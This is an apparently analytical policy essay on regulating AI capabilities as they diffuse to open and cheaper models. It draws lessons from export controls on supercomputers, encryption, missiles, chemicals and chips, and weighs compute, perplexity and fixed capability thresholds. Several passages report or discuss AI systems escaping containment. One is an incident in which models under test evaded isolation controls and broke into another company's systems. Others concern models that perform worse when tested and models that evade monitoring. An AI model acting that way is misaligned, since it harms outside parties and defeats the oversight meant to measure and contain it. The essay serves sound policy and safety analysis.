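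Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will succeed. Progress might be so fast that several new threats arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. By early 2025 she thought the buffer for help with known pathogens had already begun, and she quoted OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

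### Defenders with early access in 2026

In hacking, companies have started to make deliberate use of the buffer before capabilities spread. OpenAI wrote in a cybersecurity plan that advanced hacking capability was unlikely to remain with a few American laboratories for long, and proposed giving trusted defenders wider access to its tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. OpenAI wants them to find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available. By 10 August, it was publicising the expansion of its Daybreak programme under a title that included the words "as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows" (recorded by ConductAtlas, 2026).

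Meta's framework includes a similar step. When a model reaches the company's hacking threshold, Meta will study whether it helps attackers or defenders more. Meta will also consider, but does not promise, early access for major software companies, widely used open-source projects and security firms.

These documents are better evidence that companies believe defenders get a useful head start than that defenders have used it well. To judge that, we would need to know how many serious flaws defenders fixed because of early access, and how many users had installed the fixes when open models caught up. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in selling defensive tools. The length of the head start is clearer. Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Claude Mythos 5 on hacking in about five months, so defenders had about that long to deal with the flaws a model of that level could find.

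The buffer also depends on the danger starting only when a capability spreads. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during tests and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards to measure what they could do. Outside defenders had no buffer because the attack came before the models were released.

### Which protections keep their value

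When a model is no longer labeled dangerous, whether that matters depends on which protection it loses. Safeguards that block harmful requests become much less useful once attackers can get the same help from an open model. They still help somewhat, because the largest open models need expensive hardware and some skill to run, and a careless criminal will use whatever is easiest. Protecting a model's weights against theft also matters less if people can download equally capable weights for free.

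Other duties stay useful longer. A report that criminals have misused a model helps defenders even if fifty other models could have given the same help, and the most widely used models will probably produce the most such reports. Testing is most valuable for the first model with a capability, but testing a cheap successor can show whether it has lost the original's safeguards. A single label that switches every duty on or off at once is therefore poorly suited to the problem.

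The marginal risk argument is weakest when a model causes harm on its own. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, where an attacker chooses among the available tools and one more tool makes little difference. When an AI agent breaks into a company's systems without being told to, no attacker is choosing a tool. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that loss of control has no baseline, since a world without AI has no risk of losing control of it. Toner limits her case for adaptation to misuse, because people have long experience of powerful tools in bad hands but no experience of machines more capable than they are. If fifty companies run agents that might escape their controls, the fiftieth company's agents can do damage that the other forty-nine companies' agents would not have done.

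## What export control lists did when technology spread

Governments faced the problem of dangerous technology getting cheaper long before AI, through their controls on exports. An export control list names the goods, software and technical information that a company needs a licence to export. Many entries cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and these entries often set a numerical threshold, such as the speed of a computer or the range of a missile. Governments have raised some of these thresholds many times and left others unchanged for decades.

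Whether a limit rises as technology spreads depends mostly on the entry's purpose. Some entries protect a government's lead over its rivals in military and intelligence tools. A lead is relative, so the limit can rise as everyone's technology improves. Other entries are meant to prevent a harm such as a nerve gas attack, which is just as deadly when more people can carry one out. The UK government's *UK Export Control List* (2025) contains both kinds and marks each entry with a letter for the international agreement behind it.

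### Supercomputers that became desktops

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study commissioned by the US government, reports that for the first seven years the two countries worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines of the day. Their definition of a supercomputer therefore moved with the frontier. The two governments never published its terms, and manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary.

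In 1991 the governments replaced the list with a numerical threshold. A computer now counted as a supercomputer if its rating, calculated from the hardware's design, was at least 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Ordinary products soon reached the threshold. When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company was building workstations that exceeded it.

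McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace the later limits in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress:

| Year announced | Limit (MTOPS) | What the limit applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China |
| 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in those countries |
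| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in those countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in those countries |

From 1996, buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while buyers in countries such as Iran and North Korea could almost never get one. The limits in the table apply to slightly different sales, but they rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the supercomputer limit of 1992.

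Products already on the market prompted the later increases. According to the rule's text on vLex, the government raised the limit to 85,000 because buyers could link personal computers into a cluster as powerful as a much larger machine. The 190,000 limit matched the performance of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

Some of the machines that export controls no longer covered could still do dangerous work. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, which was above the 1992 limit but below the 1994 one. In June 1998 the US Department of Energy concluded that India and Pakistan, which had just tested nuclear devices, might now make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS in their weapons programmes. By then, civilian buyers in both countries could import machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence.

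It's hard to see how officials could have kept the old limits, though. They loosened them because they could no longer keep the machines from anyone. The BIS, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, expected American companies to be selling single chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS by early 2000. It also said the national security agencies had found no definite line between levels of computing power that mattered for security and levels that didn't.

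### A floor and a ceiling

Goodman and colleagues wanted a repeatable method to replace the bargaining between industry and government agencies. They started from three premises, all of which must hold for a threshold to make sense: some problems of great importance to national security require powerful computers, hostile countries have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems, and powerful computers have features that let governments control them.

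The method uses these premises to set a range of acceptable thresholds. The floor of the range is the performance of the most powerful computers that governments cannot control, either because they are too common to track or because hostile countries already have them. A threshold below the floor would burden sellers without preventing buyers from getting the computers. To judge which computers were too common, Goodman and colleagues looked at the number of units sold, the size of the machines, the number of resellers and the ease of upgrading. They assumed that the market for a new computer would mature within two years.

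To find the ceiling, the researchers asked the engineers and officials who did each military job what was the smallest computer they could use for it, then looked up that computer's MTOPS rating. The ceiling is the lowest of these ratings above the floor. A threshold higher than the ceiling would release the computers needed for the job with that rating from export controls.

| Date | Floor (MTOPS) | Nearest group of military uses above the floor | Room for a threshold |
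|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 | 7,000 (research and weapons design) | About 5,000–7,000 |
| Late 1996 or 1997 | About 7,500 | 10,000 (military operations) | About 7,500–10,000 |
| Before 2000 | More than 16,000 | Neither group | None, unless more demanding uses appear |

Within the range, a cautious government would choose a number near the floor and control everything it could. A government that cared more about sales would choose the ceiling, which would still cover every use that a control could affect. Goodman and colleagues also suggested comparing the number of machines for sale at each level with the number of military uses there, so that officials could stop controlling a few military uses where the market was large.

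Once the floor passes the ceiling for every important use, no threshold is defensible. The floor kept rising, while the ceiling for a given job tended to fall as better software and algorithms reduced the computing it required. Only new, more demanding jobs could keep the ceiling above the floor. Goodman and colleagues therefore recommended a review at least once a year, and complained that the government usually put reviews off until industry pressure built up. Their 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found hardware controls still viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

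The method applies fairly directly to AI models. The floor would be the best model that anyone can download, and the ceiling would be the weakest model that gives some dangerous kind of help. About five months after Claude Mythos 5 was released, an open model matched it at hacking. If Mythos 5 was the weakest model with a dangerous level of skill, a licensing rule set at that level was defensible for about five months.

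### What the auditors objected to

The Clinton administration relied on the Stanford study when it set the limits of January 1996. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, now called the Government Accountability Office, examined that decision in *Export Controls* (1998) and found two serious weaknesses in the study.

Goodman and colleagues didn't show with evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. Their criteria were vague. They wrote that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand machines. They also wrote that the cost of stopping leaks was no longer tolerable, but didn't estimate that cost.

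The study also described only how the United States used powerful computers, although its task included assessing what hostile countries could do with them. Its principal author told the auditors that the government didn't collect enough data to do this. After the study, the administration raised the limits without doing its own threat assessment. Officials couldn't explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS as the limit for military buyers in countries such as Russia and China, which was well below the level the study considered controllable.

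Export licences for computers fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a Chinese buyer was civilian or military, often without information that only the government had. Seventeen computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

Both sides could have been right, because they were partly arguing about different reasons for giving up a control. Goodman and colleagues argued that American machines would leak to hostile countries regardless of the rules. GAO concluded that those countries could not easily buy comparable machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions, because American companies dominated the market and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls.

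In testimony in 2000, GAO added that "widely available" and "uncontrollable" were not clearly defined and did not appear in law or regulation. After the control threshold rose to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) asked for more thorough analysis. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that GAO also wanted to abandon MTOPS because the measure ignored memory and the connections between machines, and that two other expert reviews agreed.

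### Foreign availability

The principle behind GAO's question is called foreign availability. If foreign sellers can supply an item of similar quality in sufficient quantity, refusing to export it only costs domestic companies sales. The US Export Administration Act of 1979 contained a version of this test. The marginal risk argument about AI models is similar, since both depend on what a buyer could get elsewhere.

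Foreign availability influenced computer controls more than the law required. A president could lift a control without studying foreign availability. But in 1997 Congress required a report before each increase in the level at which exporters had to notify the government of computer sales to countries such as Russia and China. The report had to cover foreign availability, the military uses of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO found that the administration based its decisions on availability, not on an assessment of the dangers.

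About 40 countries coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced the Cold War system in 1996. According to the encyclopedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement*, members must consider four things before they list an item: whether countries outside the group can supply it, whether members can control its export effectively, whether they can describe it clearly and objectively, and whether another agreement already covers it. None of the four is directly about how much harm the item could do, although members consider that elsewhere. The first two would make it hard to list open-weight AI models.

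### A new measure in 2006

The Wassenaar countries agreed in 2005 to stop using MTOPS, and the United States adopted the replacement in BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). MTOPS overrated ordinary computers, partly because it counted short, low-precision calculations that cheap chips could by then do very quickly for video and sound. It also underrated vector processors, specialised chips that apply one operation to a long row of numbers at once.

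The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision calculations and weights them by type of processor:

APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × N

V is the peak speed of a computer's vector processors and N that of its other processors, both in trillions of operations per second. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT), which a vector machine reached at 0.83 trillion operations per second and a cluster of ordinary chips at 2.5 trillion. BIS wrote that it set the limit in recognition of foreign availability, as shown by Chinese clusters on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. The formula let officials keep controlling specialised machines while releasing the kind China could already build.

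BIS raised the 2006 limit in 2011, and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012), published in the Federal Register, raised it again to 3 WT. Export figures that the chip company AMD (2026) published in April list one of its server processors at 5.391 WT, more than seven times the 2006 limit for a whole computer.

The 2006 rule also kept an extremely low computer limit for countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Controls for these countries began at 6 MTOPS, about the performance of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s, which BIS converted to 0.00001 WT. The aim was to withhold computers from those governments as far as possible, so the spread of better computers elsewhere was no reason to raise the limit.

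### Encryption

Encryption is a closer precedent for AI models than computers are because it is software, which people can copy. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys had up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number.

Cheaper computing soon made such keys insecure. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using a network of university computers. By then the government had begun to allow exports with 56-bit keys under certain conditions, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine. Meanwhile, foreign companies were selling stronger encryption, and programmers had published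 the source code of strong products.

In January 2000 the US government relaxed its export controls on encryption, once the intelligence advantage they had protected was gone. Companies could export ordinary commercial products with keys of any length after a technical review, except to embargoed countries, and people could publish encryption code after little more than a notification. Tools for breaking encryption stayed on the control list, and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) gave them a separate entry.

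Holding the limit for so long also weakened security at home. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted keys deliberately weakened for export in the 1990s. An attacker could trick a browser and a server into using one and then read the traffic.

### Missiles

Seven Western governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its strictest category covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A simple nuclear warhead weighed roughly 500 kilograms, and 300 kilometres was about the range an attacker would need in the smallest likely theatres of war. Members promise to refuse nearly all exports in this category, whatever the buyer's stated purpose.

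The threshold for the strictest missile controls has stayed at a range of 300 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms while rocket technology has spread to many more countries. It also applies to what a missile could do if modified, so one advertised with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of a tonne falls in the strictest category if it could carry 500 kilograms farther than 300 kilometres. The rules became stricter as governments learned more about the danger, and in 1993 the members extended them to missiles for chemical and biological weapons, which can be much lighter.

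The effect of the Missile Technology Control Regime is difficult to measure. Argentina gave up its Condor II missile in the early 1990s, partly because of American pressure and the difficulty of buying parts. North Korea, which never joined the regime, built missiles with much longer ranges and sold them to Iran and Pakistan. The controls probably slowed several programmes and made them more expensive, but they didn't stop a determined state with a willing supplier.

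The Missile Technology Control Regime also held back civilian work, since a rocket that launches satellites can carry a warhead. In 1993 Russia agreed under American pressure not to give India's space agency the technology for an advanced rocket engine, and India first flew its own version successfully in 2014. Foreign competition eventually weakened the regime's limits on drones. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to countries that the United States had turned down. In 2020 the US government decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as part of a less restricted category.

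### Chemical and biological weapons

The Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, has coordinated controls on chemicals, pathogens and laboratory equipment since 1985. Australia proposed it after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly from materials bought legally abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons themselves.

German chemists discovered the nerve gas sarin in 1938, and in 1995 a Japanese cult made enough of it to attack the Tokyo subway. Sarin is still on the strictest of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three lists, even though the knowledge is old and a private group has shown it can use it. Members added the Novichok family of nerve agents to the same list after an attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018.

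The Chemical Weapons Convention places lighter duties on common chemicals. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but factories now use it in large quantities to make plastics. It is on the convention's most lenient list, under which a plant must declare production above 30 tonnes a year and may be inspected. Chlorine is so common that it isn't on any list, but using it as a weapon is still illegal because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended for that purpose.

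By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons that the convention's members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. The convention burdens thousands of industrial sites, which must report to governments and admit inspectors, and companies that need licences for ingredients with innocent uses, such as a chemical used to make both mustard gas and ink. It has not ended chemical attacks. Syria used sarin in 2017, four years after it joined.

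### Chips since 2022

American chip policy has moved between limits that rise with the frontier and limits that stay fixed. For years the United States tried to keep China a couple of generations behind in advanced chips, so the limit could rise as chips improved. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and that the country had to keep as large a lead as possible. The controls introduced that October set fixed performance limits. If they had stayed fixed, the gap between the best chips and those China could buy would have grown with every generation.

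BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says that controlling the chips is critical for limiting the development of weapons of mass destruction and advanced weapons systems, and also stresses that the United States must maintain its technological leadership.

Nvidia responded to the controls by selling Chinese customers slightly weaker chips, according to The Republic of Agora (2025). The government tightened the rules a year later. The strictest category then covered chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density was at least 5.92. TPP is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation, and performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density limit prevents buyers from getting around the rule by using many small, efficient chips. For example,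 a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so it falls in the strictest category.

A milder category of controls began at a TPP of 2,400 for less dense chips, and Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368. The H20 was far slower than the banned H100 by this measure, but IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that it was 20% faster at running finished models, a task that depends partly on memory speed, which TPP doesn't count. A limit based on a single number controls only the uses that depend on what the number measures. MTOPS had a similar gap because it left out connections between computers.

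The limits moved again in January 2026, when BIS began considering direct exports to China case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips*. That TPP limit is more than four times the 4,800 threshold for the strictest category. The government still refuses most other exports of advanced AI chips to China. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes a debate over whether to ban all such chips, keep fixed limits, or adopt a sliding scale that protects only the frontier.

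Other controls have become stricter. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In early December, Congress was considering tighter chip controls in its annual defence bill (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, 2026). For now, the limit has risen for some direct sales, while controls on other routes to the same computing power have widened.

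### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, the Biden administration put the weights of AI models on the control list for the first time. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with exceptions for trusted companies and countries. Customers abroad could still use the models through apps and other online services. Open-weight models were exempt.

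The control initially covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It exempted closed models above that threshold if they ranked below the best open model. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes this as a comparison of how powerful the models are, while ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a comparison of training operations, which lets the threshold "float upwards" as developers publish larger open models.

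The two descriptions can give different answers. Suppose the best open model took 4 × 10^26 operations to train, and a company has a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 but is better because it uses newer methods. The closed model is exempt if the test compares operations, but the company needs a licence if the test compares power. A company could ask BIS to classify its model, and ArentFox Schiff mentions that the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy could give technical opinions.

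At first the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would probably have decided every case, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of the time, had used less than half that. Later, any developer anywhere could have raised the threshold for everybody by publishing a larger open model. If a Chinese company had published one trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, American companies could have exported the weights of closed models trained with up to that many operations without a licence, whatever those models could do.

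Exempting closed models that are weaker than the best open model applies the foreign availability principle to AI. The exemption fits the framework's aim of protecting a technological lead, but it fits the other aim less well. BIS also justified the control by the danger that AI would help non-experts design and produce chemical or biological weapons, and a better open model does not reduce that danger. For this second aim, the exemption makes sense only if an attacker would use the open model instead.

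BIS's second reason for following the frontier was that delaying the spread of the most advanced weights would give people time to understand the risks of each generation and develop safeguards, much like Toner's adaptation buffer. The floating threshold was never tried, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* lists it as defunct.

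### China's draft list

China's draft export controls on AI also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry published the draft on 16 October 2026, and it covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft applies to running restricted models on computers abroad, but not to giving foreigners access through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

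The draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. If the final rules apply this to new open releases, the government could review a model before its developer published it, a step the American framework did not include. This would matter because most leading open models are Chinese. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

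### Where the parallel fails

Computers spread one shipment at a time, so the floor rose over years and officials could predict it, whereas model weights spread all at once. Goodman and colleagues could argue about whether computers became hard to track at 200 machines or several thousand, but one leaked copy is enough to make a model hard to track. BIS warned that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world "instantaneously". Unlike an old supercomputer, a file of weights needs no spare parts and doesn't wear out.

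Checks after the sale also work differently for open models, because nobody can inspect every laptop that might hold a copy. With exported computers, American officials could visit a machine in China if the authorities let them in, although GAO noted that these visits showed where the machine was but not how its owner used it. By January 2002, the officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections.

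The missile and chemical weapons lists, which stayed strict as technology spread, depend on controlling physical things. A person who knows how to make sarin still needs the ingredients, and governments can watch the companies that sell them. The lists generally exempt information that is already public, even about weapons, so they too stop restricting knowledge once it has spread. An AI model that gives advice about weapons is more like the recipe than the ingredients. The history of these lists therefore supports controlling what an attacker would still need after getting the advice, such as synthetic DNA, more strongly than controlling model weights.

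According to *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009), international export controls assume that governments can know whom to direct them against, control the transfer of technology, and define the controlled items. The first two assumptions partly hold for a closed model, because a company can vet its customers and guard the weights. Neither holds for an open model, and defining the items is difficult for both.

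The case for regulating widely available capabilities is stronger in AI law than in export control. An export licence mainly decides whether a foreign buyer gets the item, so refusing one achieves little if the buyer can go elsewhere. AI laws can impose duties such as testing and incident reporting, which are still of some use when the same capability is available from other sources. They also apply to models sold at home, which export rules largely ignore. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model for domestic rules, because it requires inspections and reporting at factories in member countries, including factories that never export.

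## Definitions built to keep spread capabilities in scope

The 300-kilometre missile limit has lasted for decades because it describes what a missile can do, regardless of how many countries can build one. A definition of dangerous AI could also rest on something that stays the same when a rival releases a better model, such as a dangerous ability, the strictest threshold regulators have set so far, the company behind the model, or the field in which the model is dangerous.

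### Fixed capability thresholds

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* treats fixed capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safeguards, up to a pause in development. These thresholds cover any model that can do a specified dangerous thing. The paper uses compute only as a first filter.

The paper recommends basing each capability threshold on a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. Many industries have one. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most one failure that would prevent a safe landing per billion flight-hours. An AI company would set a similar limit, map the steps by which a model could lead to harm, and place the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit. The paper recommends against letting risk estimates alone decide whether a company may release a model, because the estimates are still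 highly unreliable and companies would have a reason to underestimate the risk.

This method can give different thresholds for closed and open models. Suppose a government tolerates an increase of 0.2 percentage points in the yearly chance of a biological attack, and ten groups a year attempt one. If a closed model's safeguards keep out all but one group, the model could raise that group's chance of success by 0.2 points before reaching the limit. An open model is available to all ten groups, so it would reach the limit by raising each group's chance by about 0.02 points. The paper also warns that companies set thresholds too strictly if they consider only whether harm is possible, not how likely it is.

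The best argument for a fixed capability threshold is that coverage depends on whether a model has the dangerous capability. An old frontier model stays in scope for as long as it has that capability, and a cheap new model that matches it is in scope from its first day, whatever its training compute. The narrow biology model is in scope too, unless lawmakers limit the rule to general-purpose models.

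The main objection to these definitions is that they require testing a very large number of models. If ten of 1,000 small models were dangerous, a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would flag nine dangerous models and about 50 harmless ones. Roughly five out of six flagged models would be harmless, and the test would miss one dangerous model. Testing only the largest models would give fewer false alarms but would miss the cheap copies that the rule is meant to catch.

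Regulators could reply that they don't have to test every model with equal care. In the example, a cheap automated test narrows 1,000 models to about 59, which experts could then examine by hand. This lowers the cost but doesn't help with models that do worse in tests than in use. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects coming models to become more aware of when someone is testing them. Staged testing also does little about altered copies of open models, because a person who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model is unlikely to submit the result to a regulator.

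A government could instead apply the risk threshold directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, consider this the ideal form of regulation if governments can carry it out well. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the company would have to keep it below a maximum, such as a 1% chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. The company could choose the cheapest way to do so, such as using less efficient but safer algorithms. Lifland and colleagues concede that risk assessment is subjective, which leaves the system more vulnerable to incompetent or malicious governments.

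Their example also shows that a per-company limit allows more total risk as capabilities spread. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year. If five companies each ran that risk independently, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 45%, even though every company obeyed the rule. A regulator worried about diffusion would have to limit total risk and lower each company's share as more companies caught up.

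### One general score

Testing would be much simpler if a single number could show how dangerous a model is. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposes perplexity as such a number. Under the proposal, AI developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The limits are meant to slow the leading developers down, not to define which models a law covers, but perplexity could also serve as a fixed legal threshold.

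Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has never seen and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next token. If p_i is the probability it gave to the i-th token that actually came, and the passage has N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N)

Lower log-perplexity is better. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1 to the four tokens of a passage, its log-perplexity is 0.69. Its perplexity is e^0.69, or about 2, so its average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7. He doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them today.

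Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as a fixed line. If better methods let a developer reach the same score with a tenth of the compute, perplexity still measures how well the resulting model predicts text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason. An old frontier model would keep its score and stay in scope, and a later model that predicted text equally well would also be in scope.

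The score covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on the company's behalf. He published Anthropic's scores and called the measure an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

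A perplexity limit does not capture progress from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's reply, Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on a score of general capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining result, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

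OpenAI's figures show how large this gap can become. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved greatly. A perplexity threshold that covered GPT-5.2 would also have covered GPT-4. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws relied too heavily on the scale of pretraining while companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. He also suggested that gains from pretraining might be running out, but that turned out to be wrong, as OpenAI's pretraining scores have improved sharply since GPT-5.3.

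Kaplan's other two objections are about incentives. A developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the score gets worse but the model doesn't. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks for a model to practise on, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

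*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a developer could game such a limit. The developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test passage a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones. To catch those, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

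Scores from different developers are also hard to compare, because each developer divides text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that −(ln p_1 + … + ln p_N) is 100 for both. If one developer splits the passage into 140 tokens and the other into 180, their scores are 0.71 and 0.56. A limit of 0.7 would allow the first model and forbid the second. Dividing by the number of words instead of tokens removes the difference, and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments were not hard. Larsen and colleagues agree that a third party could easily build a shared test.

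Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. They expect developers to improve the standard over time and see its gaps as a reason to add further limits. They worry more that companies would keep inventing better training methods without using them. If someone leaked or stole those methods, other developers could catch up quickly. A limit that holds back only the largest models could therefore let companies accumulate methods that later make dangerous models cheaper.

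Perplexity is an unreliable test of whether the cheap model that matches an old leader is in scope. The model is in scope if its developer reproduced the older model's pretraining result, but if it started from a weaker base and made up the difference through distillation or reinforcement learning, it can be just as dangerous and still have a permitted score. Perplexity isn't a useful measure for the narrow biology model, which may not predict ordinary text at all.

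A general capability score for the finished model could replace compute as the first filter, followed by tests for particular dangers. Lifland and colleagues suggest using the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests added to make gaming harder. Alongside pretraining loss, Kaplan wants to track the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The tests for particular dangers are needed because a general score can't establish how dangerous a model is in a particular field. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only about three months behind the leaders in general ability but much further behind at hacking, and a model specialised for hacking could be closer to the leaders at hacking than in general ability.

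### A bar that can tighten but never loosen

A tightening-only rule lets regulators lower the level of capability at which a model is in scope, but not raise it. If b is the bar that regulators would choose in a given year, the bar that applies is

bar this year = the lower of b and last year's bar

On a scale like the Epoch index, regulators might set the bar at 150 in 2026. If they found in 2027 that models scoring 140 could already do serious harm, they would lower the bar to 140. If they were overloaded in 2028 and preferred 160, the bar would still stay at 140. No law described so far works this way. The FRONTIER Act's July text let officials move the compute threshold only upwards, and the clause dropped from SB 1047 would have kept the required performance at the 2024 level.

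The rule would work well for cheap copies of frontier models. If regulators had set the cutoff in 2023 at GPT-4's score of 126 on Epoch AI's index, it would have covered the open-weight Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2, even though that model's estimated training compute was below the EU threshold. GPT-4 would also stay in scope. A narrow biology model would still fall outside the rule because its general score is low.

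Such a rule also works well with a definition tied to the frontier. Regulators could start by covering the best models, which people know least about, and then keep every later model of the same ability in scope. They would not need to know in advance which abilities are dangerous.

The objection is that the rule makes mistakes permanent. If officials had never been able to raise the American supercomputer limit of 1992, it would have covered every new desktop computer by 2004. Regulators who set a threshold too low would burden a growing number of harmless models and could not correct the error. Knowing this, they might hesitate to lower it even when they had good evidence of danger, and companies would fight much harder over the initial threshold.

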